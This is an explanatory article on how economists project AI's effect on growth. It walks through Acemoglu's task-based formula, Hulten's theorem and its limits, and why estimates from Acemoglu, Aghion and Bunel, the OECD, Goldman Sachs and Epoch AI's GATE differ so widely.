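# Conservative Assumptions and Modelling Choices in Projections of AI-Driven Economic Growth

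## What does a growth projection for AI measure, and what makes one conservative?

A growth projection for artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how much faster an economy will grow, or how much larger it will become, because people and firms use AI. Banks, universities, international organisations and AI research groups have published many of them since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These estimates have begun to enter official planning. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, now assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in one measure of productivity.

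Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of that gap reflects disagreement about what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt it. Some of it arises because forecasters report different quantities. One economist gives a ten-year total, another a yearly rate, and a third the growth of a hypothetical economy in which machines do all the work.

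### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and growth figures normally exclude inflation. GDP can rise just because more people work, so economists judge how well an economy works by its labour productivity, which is output per hour or per worker. US GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI*.

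Labour productivity can rise because workers get more equipment, or because they get more out of the equipment they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures only the second effect. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings and software. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same staff raises its labour productivity but not its TFP. If it instead finds a better way to schedule the oven it already has, it raises both.

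A projected gain from AI can double depending on whether it is measured in total factor productivity (TFP) or GDP. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent if firms add capital in proportion, and by up to 1.56 percent if they invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation. Acemoglu does not treat the larger figure as a greater benefit to households, because the extra investment reduces what they could have consumed.

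Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth*, estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity gain is roughly one and a half times the TFP gain, a difference that writers who compare forecasts often miss. A commentary in AI Frontiers, for example, contrasts a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points with OECD estimates barely above 0.5, but the Goldman Sachs figure is for labour productivity and the OECD figures are for TFP. The top of the OECD range for labour productivity is 0.9 points, which reduces the gap from threefold to less than twofold.

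### Totals, rates and what lasts

Differences between percentages are measured in percentage points, so growth that goes from 2 percent a year to 3 percent rises by one point. When the total gain is small, dividing it by the number of years gives about the right yearly rate. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years comes to about 0.07 points a year (he gives 0.064). Compounding matters more for larger gains, because each year's growth applies to an economy that the previous year has already enlarged. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years raises output by 16 percent rather than 15, because 1.015 multiplied by itself ten times is 1.16. The number of years output takes to double is about 70 divided by the growth rate, which is 35 years at 2 percent and 15 years at 4.7 percent.

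An economy that produces 100 today and grows by 2 percent a year without AI would produce 121.9 after ten years. Adding Acemoglu's upper limit for TFP to that growth rate would raise output to 122.7, and adding 1.5 percentage points a year would raise it to 141. Output would reach 523 if the economy grew by 18 percent a year, and almost 1,400 if it grew by 30 percent.

Mixing totals with annual rates produces large errors. The same commentary in AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between the projections of Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. That ratio appears to come from dividing Korinek's 18 percent a year by 0.71 percent, the ten-year total in an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper. Comparing annual rates gives a ratio above two hundred.

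You also can't tell from a yearly growth rate whether faster growth will last. A level effect is a one-off rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. The two look the same in the statistics while a level effect is under way. If AI makes an economy 10 percent larger over a decade than it would otherwise have been and then adds nothing more, growth runs about one percentage point faster for those ten years and then returns to its old rate, but the economy stays 10 percent larger.

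*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI's boost to US TFP growth will rise until 2032 and then mostly fade. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030, 0.2 at the peak in 2032, and about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. AI permanently adds just under 0.04 points a year, but only indirectly, by enlarging the sectors that use it most, which were already growing faster than the rest of the economy.

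A growth effect makes a substantial difference over longer periods. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes a 2023 illustration by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which gives a level effect of 18 percent over ten years. They then add a lasting percentage point to annual growth, reasoning that more productive researchers and engineers will also innovate faster. Without AI, productivity in their baseline rises 33 percent in twenty years. The level effect alone raises that to about 57 percent, and with both effects output nearly doubles.

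Writers on AI also use two terms for the upper end of the range. Transformative AI changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Explosive growth is about ten times today's rate or more. The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so writers often set the threshold at 30 percent.

### The published numbers side by side

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) gave Goldman Sachs' first estimate. Within months the bank followed it with a forecast that included dates, summarised in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch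 AI, is a simulation of the world economy whose settings users can change. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends the OECD team's earlier work to the large rich economies.

| Projection | Year | Country | Horizon | Measure | Added growth a year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | 10 years | TFP | at most 0.07 |
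| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | 10 years | GDP | 0.09–0.15 |
| CBO, via Third Way | 2026 | US | 2026–2036 | TFP | 0.1 |
| Arnon | 2025 | US | to 2035 | TFP | 0.15 on average |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 2024 | US | 10 years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 2024 | US | 10 years | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | Highly exposed G7 countries, such as the US and UK | 10 years | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
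| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | US | the year 2034 | GDP | 0.4 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | US | 10 years after widespread adoption | Labour productivity | about 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | A stylised advanced economy | after full automation, in year 20 | GDP | about 16 |
| *GATE*, default settings | 2025 | World | by 2035 | World output | about 27 |

In the last two rows, added growth is total growth minus a baseline. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their business-as-usual case, and GATE's default run reaches 30 percent, compared with 3 percent today. Some compilations don't subtract the baseline. Cunningham's draft table, for example, lists the full 18 percent as excess growth.

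Goldman Sachs's two figures differ because they cover different periods. The 1.5 points apply to the decade after most firms have adopted the technology, whenever that decade begins, so they are not a forecast for the decade to 2035. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* compared them with average productivity growth of 1.3 percent in the decade to 2022, so the bank was describing a doubling. The 0.4 points apply to a calendar year in which adoption is still under way, and the bank's figure for 2027 is only 0.1, as Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported.

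Neither of the two largest numbers is an ordinary forecast. Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do all human work within twenty years, so their 18 percent is at most a forecast of what happens if that assumption holds. GATE's default run is stranger because, as *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out, it has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027.

Benzell hosts that podcast with another economist, Andrey Fradkin, and the figure astonished them both. Epoch AI does not defend it as a forecast either. *Announcing GATE* concedes that the default run immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI development, calls such results unrealistic, and advises against reading the outcomes as precise predictions. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

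Cunningham quotes three other estimates that fall in the middle of the table: about 0.2 points a year for Europe from economists at the International Monetary Fund, about 0.3 for the euro area from work for the European Central Bank, and a median of 0.68 from the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Authors also revise their estimates. A later version of the OECD paper raised its TFP range to 0.3–0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*.

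### Three senses of "conservative"

A conservative assumption leans towards a smaller effect of AI where the evidence is uncertain. Economists and their critics use "conservative" for three different practices.

A projection can be conservative because its author chose a low value for an input. Acemoglu and Arnon both start from the same ratings of how much of each work task an AI system could do. Arnon counts a task if AI could do more than half of it, while Acemoglu in effect counts only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent. Acemoglu therefore finds that 20 percent of the economy's work is open to AI, and Arnon finds 40 percent. A reader who thinks an input is too low can replace it and redo the calculation. When Acemoglu does this himself, assuming larger gains for programmers or cheaper chips, his ten-year total rises from 0.66 to about 0.9 percent.

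A projection may also leave out a channel through which AI could add to growth, and changing the inputs will not make up for the omission. Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Arnon leaves out new products and any effect on innovation. Such omissions usually lower the result, but not always. Arnon notes that AI could make some products worse and that its effect on innovation could be positive or negative. Acemoglu considers harmful new activities, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, and in a calculation he calls very speculative, GDP rises by 2 percent while welfare falls by 0.72 percent.

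The remaining practice is to count only technology that already exists. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object that the low estimates consider only the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The objection is partly right about Acemoglu. The task ratings he uses allow for some anticipated improvement, but his 27 percent figure for labour savings is the average of two early experiments, one of which used ChatGPT-3.5. Arnon lets the savings grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades but, like Acemoglu, keeps the ratings of individual tasks fixed. A projection based on the tools of 2023 becomes more conservative as the tools improve.

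"Conservative" describes single assumptions better than whole projections, because the size of a projected total does not show whether the assumptions behind it lean low or high. Acemoglu's total is low, yet he offers 0.66 percent as an upper bound, and he argues that the early experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI, which lowers the bound to 0.53 percent. GATE's total is high, but Erdil and colleagues warn that it may give an "excessively conservative" estimate because it omits the effect of AI on research outside the AI industry. They also warn that it ignores shortages of training data, which could make its timetable for automation too optimistic.

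Whether a low growth projection is conservative also depends on what it is for. An engineer making a conservative estimate of the traffic on a bridge guesses high, because the danger lies in guessing low. For a treasury that borrows against future tax revenue, the danger lies in guessing high. Arnon's group has a very preliminary estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, and low growth is the careful assumption for a government tempted to spend that money in advance. For the officials who run unemployment insurance and retraining, a low projection is the risky one, because it gives them little reason to prepare for large job losses.

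## How does the standard formula turn savings on tasks into economic growth?

Most of the smaller projections come from multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI is expected to affect by the expected cost savings on that work. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is the best-known result of this method. The calculation depends on a model of how firms divide up work and on Hulten's theorem from 1978, and both limit how the result can be interpreted.

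### An economy made of tasks

In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, and firms give each one to people or to machines. A hospital's tasks include diagnosis, record-keeping, cleaning and billing. Technology changes the economy by changing what each task costs and by moving some tasks from people to machines.

In symbols, the amount of task *i* that gets done is

yᵢ = aᵢlᵢ + bᵢkᵢ

where lᵢ is hours of labour, kᵢ is hours of machine time, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts of the task that an hour of each produces. If the wage is w and an hour of machine time costs r, one unit of the task costs w/aᵢ when a person does it and r/bᵢ when a machine does. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. Total output is a function of all the tasks together, Y = F(y₁, …, yₙ).

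AI can raise aᵢ, so that people who still do the task work faster, or it can raise bᵢ until a machine can do the task more cheaply than a person. Acemoglu, who developed this framework with the economist Pascual Restrepo, calls the first effect task complementarity and the second automation.

Automating a task raises productivity only by the difference between the cost of having a person do it and the cost of having a machine do it. If a clerk handles an insurance claim for $20 and software handles it for $19, automation saves the economy $1. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much each automated task saves as well as how many tasks are automated.

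### Hulten's theorem with two tasks

Suppose an economy consists of surveying firms that inspect buildings and write reports. Out of every $100 of costs, inspections take $80 and reports take $20. AI then cuts the cost of writing a report by 10 percent. The firms save $2, so the same output costs $98, and $100 of labour and equipment now produces 100/98, or about 1.02, times as much as before. TFP has risen by about 2 percent, which is the 10 percent saving times the 20 percent share of costs.

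That calculation holds the mix of tasks fixed. Once reports are cheaper, firms might write longer ones and inspect a little less. Allowing for this, the change in the cost of a unit of output is

% change in cost = s₁ × (% change in cost of task 1) + s₂ × (% change in cost of task 2) + effect of changing the mix

where s₁ and s₂ are the two tasks' shares of total cost. For a small change, the last term is close to zero. The firms had already chosen the cheapest mix, and near the lowest point of any smooth curve a small step in either direction barely changes the height. (Mathematicians call this the envelope theorem.) What remains is each task's share times its own saving, added up over all tasks.

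The economist Charles Hulten proved the general version. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, writes it as a sum of each sector's productivity gain, weighted by the sector's sales divided by GDP. Sectors sell to each other as well as to households, so these weights can add up to more than one. A gain in steelmaking is weighted by all steel sales, even though most steel ends up inside other products. If the gain applies to only one input, such as labour, the weight is smaller because it includes only the sector's spending on that input, divided by GDP.

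Three conditions have to hold:

- **Small changes.** A large gain alters the shares themselves, and the effect of changing the mix no longer vanishes.
- **Efficient markets.** The price of a task has to measure what one more unit of it is worth to society. If a monopolist charges far more than a product costs to make, society gains more from extra output of it than the formula implies. If an activity harms bystanders, society gains less.
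- **Constant returns to scale.** Doubling every input has to double output. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that this excludes less than it seems to, because an economist can represent diminishing returns as a fixed input, such as land, that earns the profits.

The theorem also assumes that the supply of labour is fixed and that everyone finds work. The hours surveyors save on reports count as a gain only if someone puts them to use.

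### Acemoglu's calculation

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| US labour tasks open to AI, weighted by pay | 20% |
| Share of those tasks on which AI is profitable | 23% |
| Tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on the labour cost of an affected task | 27% |
| Saving on its total cost | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 20 percent comes from task ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which Arnon also uses. Acemoglu weights each occupation by its share of US wages. The ratings do not fully distinguish cases where AI replaces a worker from cases where it helps one, and they include no date by which either will happen. Acemoglu supplies the ten-year horizon himself.

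The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of tasks on which firms would save money by using AI. They studied only computer vision, the technology that lets software interpret images, but Acemoglu extends their figure to writing, programming and all other exposed work. If AI were profitable on every exposed task instead of 23 percent of them, the same multiplication would give 2.9 percent.

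The 27 percent is the average of the savings found in an experiment on professional writing and a study of customer-support agents. Both measured how much labour AI saved, but tasks also use computers, offices and other capital, and AI does not reduce the cost of these in this calculation. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the saving by labour's share of costs in each industry. This lowers it from 27 to 14.4 percent, which implies that labour makes up about 53 percent of the cost of these tasks.

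In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu describes the 4.6 percent as the share of US tasks that AI can meaningfully affect within a decade. Most of the drop from 20 to 4.6 percent comes from an estimate of what AI costs rather than a limit on what it can do, and costs can change faster than abilities.

### From TFP to GDP

A rise in TFP makes each machine more valuable, so firms buy more machines until the return on another one falls back to its old level. In the textbook model, output eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. If labour's share is 57 percent, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises output by 1.16 percent, which is the top of Acemoglu's range for the case where capital grows in proportion to TFP.

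He starts from proportional growth because companies that use generative AI do not seem to need huge investments beyond what developers spend on building the models. Only his upper limit of 1.56 percent assumes heavier investment. He also warns that if AI models use more and more energy, the extra power generation will raise measured GDP without making households better off.

The link between TFP and GDP also helps explain the calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in which a 30 percent gain on 60 percent of the economy raises output by 18 percent. *AI and productivity* (2025), a blog post on their method, calls the calculation subtler than it looks, because the three economists measure the 60 percent by the wages paid for cognitive work. If it is a share of wages, and wages are 57 percent of GDP, TFP rises by only about 10 percent. Output still rises by 18 percent, but only after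 firms have added capital in proportion.

### The discount for hard tasks

Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53 percent includes a correction because the early experiments tested easy tasks. An easy-to-learn task has a clear measure of success, so a system can train on examples of good results. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on context and nobody can score the outcome objectively, so AI mostly has to imitate people doing similar work. Much of medicine is hard to learn in this sense. Acemoglu writes in Fortune that AI could help doctors with diagnosis and prescriptions, but only if models become much more reliable.

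Acemoglu estimates that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and supposes that AI saves a quarter as much on the remaining hard tasks. The average saving then falls to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 percent of its earlier value, and the total falls from 0.66 percent to 0.53 percent. The matching upper limit for GDP is 0.90 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative, but they do not matter much, because the total would still be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

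### What Acemoglu leaves out

Besides automation and task complementarity, AI can raise productivity by improving machines on tasks they already do (which Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation), creating new tasks, and speeding up scientific discovery. Acemoglu leaves these three channels out of his 0.66 percent estimate. Critics object that he dismisses the channels with the largest potential effects in a sentence or two each and then presents the estimate as an upper bound.

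Acemoglu leaves out deeper automation, meaning improvements to work that machines already do, because he argues that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He cites a finding by Eloundou and colleagues that jobs highly exposed to AI tend to have little exposure to robots. Critics reply that the technology behind chatbots also steers cars, trains robots and detects card fraud, all of which improve work that machines already do. They add that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from better machines for tasks already mechanised, as with electric power and Bessemer steel.

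The critics' argument is stronger. The finding about robots comes from comparing the jobs that people do, so it provides little evidence of how far AI can improve the machines that replaced people earlier. Acemoglu also states that his estimate covers all of AI, including computer vision, which factories use to inspect products.

Hulten's theorem gives a rough idea of how much the omission could matter. If equipment and software that AI could improve account for a tenth of the economy's costs, AI would have to make them only 6.6 percent more productive over ten years to add another 0.66 percent to TFP, doubling Acemoglu's total.

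Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity more than savings on existing ones. He leaves them out partly because he thinks AI research is not currently aiming at them, and partly because some will do harm. He estimates the harm from a study of social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, whose estimates imply that each user-month brings in about $53 of revenue and reduces welfare by the equivalent of $19. He applies that ratio to a 2 percent rise in GDP and gets a 0.72 percent loss of welfare.

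Critics complain that he quantifies harmful new tasks but not useful ones, and that he has no evidence that AI's new products will resemble social media. Both complaints are fair, but neither affects his main result, because the 0.66 percent doesn't include new tasks. They do weaken his claim that the total will be "no more than" 0.66 percent, since useful new tasks within ten years could push it higher even if every input in the table is right.

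Acemoglu mentions AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing new crystal structures, but expects no large effect from such advances within ten years. That timing is reasonable, since a new drug or material takes years to test and manufacture. But it is a weaker reason to leave out gains from science entirely, because modest improvements in ordinary research could also add to growth.

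The standard formula cannot determine how much AI adds to growth by making research cheaper. If a country spends 3 percent of its GDP on research and AI makes that research 20 percent cheaper, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 percent. But a discovery also benefits firms and consumers who never paid for it, so spending on research understates its value and the formula's efficiency condition fails. Economists who want to include these wider benefits need a different model. Jones and Tonetti, who measure how much of past US growth came from automation, use one in which machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in producing goods.

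The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on his blog to the first draft of Acemoglu's paper, said he would find an extra 0.71 percentage points of TFP growth a year plausible. The draft gave 0.71 percent for the whole decade, so Cowen's figure is about ten times larger. The omitted channels could close part of that gap, but nobody can tell how much from the formula alone.

### When the gains are large

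Hulten's theorem can also fail for the tasks it does cover. The table below shows how increasingly large gains in report-writing productivity affect the surveying firms, with reports starting at 20 percent of costs. In the first column of results, every building needs one inspection and one report, however cheap reports become. In the second, firms buy more reports as the price falls, and spending on reports stays at 20 percent of the total. The theorem is exact in this case if the gain is compounded, so that doubling productivity multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.2. In the third, firms can easily replace inspections with reports.

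| Productivity of report-writing | Fixed proportions | Constant shares | Easy substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Doubled | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Ten times higher | 22% | 58% | 180% |

The three columns barely differ for a 10 percent gain, but they differ by a factor of eight for a tenfold gain. With fixed proportions, output can't rise by more than 25 percent, because inspections still cost $80 even when reports are free.

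Baqaee and Farhi derive a correction to the theorem that captures this. For an economy like this one, in which workers can move freely between tasks, the gain in output (in logarithms) is approximately

λx + ½ λ(1 − λ)(θ − 1)x²

where λ is the task's share, x is the logarithm of its productivity gain, and θ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily cheap tasks can replace dear ones. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is zero when θ equals one, negative when θ is lower and positive when it is higher. It also grows with the square of the gain, so doubling x quadruples the correction.

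The correction is also an approximation, and it is poor for large gains. With fixed proportions, it gives 10.5 percent for a doubling, close to the true 11 percent, but less than 4 percent for a tenfold gain, where the true figure is 22 percent. A forecaster who expects very large gains therefore has to solve the whole model.

By contrast, the theorem can understate losses. Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity generation with the retailer Walmart, each with sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem implies that equal setbacks to the two would do equal damage, although a country can shop elsewhere more easily than it can do without power. Accounting for this kind of dependence raises their estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

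The cited studies mostly find that industries need one another's products, with elasticities of substitution well below one. A large AI gain confined to a few industries would therefore add less to the economy than Hulten's theorem predicts. But among firms in the same industry, the theorem tends to understate the gain, because customers can switch to whichever firm uses AI best.

These corrections hardly change the published projections because the inputs are small. A 14.4 percent saving on 4.6 percent of the economy's work raises output by 0.67 percent with fixed proportions, 0.72 percent with constant shares and 0.77 percent with easy substitution. Even the 30 percent gain on 60 percent of the economy comes to between 16 and 18 percent in all three cases. Getting a much larger total from Acemoglu's framework requires changing his inputs or restoring a channel he left out.

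## Why do projections built on the same formula differ tenfold?

Two months after Acemoglu released the first draft of his paper, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into his formula and got a result about ten times larger. In *AI and Growth*, they estimate that AI will raise TFP by 6.8 percent over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Gaps like this are common among forecasts that add up savings task by task, a method Haskel and Corrado call task accounting. They cite projections for labour productivity that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, most of which use this method.

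### Four inputs

The formula multiplies four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the values each team chose for them.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of exposed work on which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
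| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 3.0 is 1.10 and that of 10.3 is 2.33, so exposure accounts for 1.10/2.33, or 47 percent, of the gap. If the inputs were changed one at a time instead, the points each one adds would depend on the order. Tripling exposure adds 1.3 points to Acemoglu's total if done first and 4.6 if done last.

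Projections that multiply the same inputs can differ tenfold even if no single input differs widely between them. If four inputs are each 80 percent higher, their product is more than ten times as large.

The labour share hardly counts as a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel write that they kept Acemoglu's value of 0.57, which reproduces the 0.71 percent in his earlier draft. They seem to have taken the value from that draft before he revised it.

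Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They calculated the low end by multiplying the lowest plausible values of all the inputs, and the high end by multiplying the highest. They call 0.68 a median, but it is the product of their preferred values, and they did not calculate how likely any of these totals is.

### What counts as exposed

The two exposure figures measure different things. Acemoglu's comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues collected for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), using O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish in half the time or less with no loss of quality. Tasks for which ChatGPT alone was enough were classed as directly exposed. Tasks that would need extra software built around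 the model went into a separate category, which the paper counts fully, by half or not at all, depending on the measure.

The researchers rated the tasks themselves, as did GPT-4 and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. On the narrowest measure, the people and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.22. Both probably put most tasks in the unexposed category, which would raise the agreement rate. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters lacked experience of many of the jobs and that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

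Acemoglu's 20 percent and the 40 percent that Arnon uses both come from the same raters' judgements of how much of each task AI could do, so moving the cut-off can double the projected gain without any new evidence about AI.

Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a paper by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Pizzinelli's team rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks people do. The two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite give 19.9 and 18.5 percent, so their baseline uses the outlier. They note that the 60 percent is a share of tasks, whereas the formula needs a share of GDP, and they assume the two are similar.

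A measure based on abilities counts more work as exposed to AI. Lawyers and nurses both need to understand written text, so AI that reads well affects both jobs, even though it cannot do most of what a nurse does. A broad measure of exposure should therefore be paired with a small average saving. Aghion and Bunel instead pair it with savings measured in trials on tasks that suited AI, such as writing and programming, which probably makes their total too high.

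Acemoglu's combination errs in the other direction. He counts only tasks that AI could do almost entirely, yet assumes that it saves 27 percent of the labour on them. If a machine does 90 percent of a task, a worker should save more than that, even after checking the result. A saving of 50 percent would raise his total from 0.66 to 1.2 percent. Some discount is reasonable, because Eloundou and colleagues expected real savings to fall short of the rated savings.

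### Where the 23 percent comes from

Both teams start from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of when a firm would profit from replacing human sight with a computer vision system. It identifies 420 tasks that depend on looking at things, such as checking products for defects. It uses a survey of people who know the jobs to estimate how accurate a system would have to be, and it estimates the cost of building, running and retraining one.

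"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Vision tasks make up 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses, and automation is worthwhile for 23 percent of that, or about 0.4 percent of all pay.

That result assumes that every firm builds its own system. If one system could do the same task for the whole economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88 percent of the pay for vision tasks. If each firm still built its own, the share would reach only 49 percent, even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering.

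*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with this work and extends it by letting a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. In this model, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 percent of pay for vision tasks if each firm builds its own system, 96.7 percent if firms in the same industry group share one, and 99.6 percent if the whole economy does. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, a share of 10.8 percent would give a TFP gain of 0.31 percent over ten years, and a share of 96.7 percent would give 2.8 percent.

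Firms that use language models already share much of the cost, because a few companies train the models and sell access to everyone, and a firm can start with a subscription. Svanberg and colleagues recognise that language models carry over from one setting to another much better than vision models do, and that firms usually have plenty of text to train them on. They still expect many firms to pay for customisation, for instance to teach a model about their products. They leave open how much language work needs no customisation, which is the number needed for Acemoglu's formula.

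Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends using vision models as a guide to language models. It argues that vision models have a longer history and better cost estimates, and that they are similar enough to language models to have similar economic effects. The first two points are good reasons to study vision, but they don't show that the same percentage applies to writing emails. The 23 percent figure is probably much too low for work that a general chatbot can do without customization, but it may be closer to correct for work that depends on a firm's private records and has to be nearly free of errors.

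The percentage also comes from a different kind of AI use than the 27 percent saving. Svanberg and colleagues consider only systems good enough to replace a person on a task, whereas the trials behind the 27 percent measured the benefit of assisting workers. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the share of tasks that pass a strict test for replacing workers by the modest saving from assisting them. Assistance is much easier to achieve, since it doesn't require a custom system that matches a person's accuracy.

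Aghion and Bunel reject the 23 percent because it is based on the cost of AI staying fixed for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if the cost of a vision system fell by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel chose a 22 percent annual fall, based on an estimate of computing costs, and used the simulations to arrive at a profitable share of about 50 percent after ten years. With a 50 percent annual fall, the share would be about 80 percent.

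Aghion and Bunel's choice of 50 percent confuses the cost of computing with the cost of the whole system. The 23 percent estimate already assumes that computing becomes 22 percent cheaper every year. Engineering and data make up much of the remaining cost, and Svanberg and colleagues expect these costs to fall less predictably. When they varied the inputs separately, the price of cloud computing made little difference. The evidence that Aghion and Bunel cite therefore does not support 50 percent, although the case for shared systems could support a higher figure.

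### What the trials measured

The 27 percent saving is the average of two results. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals using ChatGPT took 40 percent less time to complete writing tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service agents at a US firm were 14 percent more productive with a tool that suggested replies.

Aghion and Bunel read the 14 percent as the gain in the first month and use 25 percent, where they say it settled a few months later. That change alone would raise the average to 32.5 percent. They also add an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 55.8 percent faster. The three results average 40 percent. Acemoglu had left out the programming experiment because its task was too narrow to represent the job.

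A productivity gain is larger, in percentage terms, than the cost saving it produces. An agent who handles 25 percent more chats an hour spends 20 percent less time on each, because 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.8. Converting this gain to a saving lowers Aghion and Bunel's average by less than two percentage points, since the other two experiments measured time directly. The conversion matters much more for large gains. For example, a 100 percent gain in productivity cuts the cost of a task by 50 percent.

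Newer evidence on programming supports Acemoglu's caution about the largest result. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 comparisons of programmers working with and without AI. The average gain is 0.33 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), or about a third of the spread in performance between programmers. Converting this gain into a percentage saving would require knowing the spread in each study.

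The 16 results differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The true effect varies between studies by about 0.47 standard deviations, which is more than the average gain. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would slow programmers down in roughly one setting in four. A forecaster who applies 55.8 percent to all programming is therefore using an unusually good case. The average is less informative about future tools, because published trials lag behind the products firms can buy.

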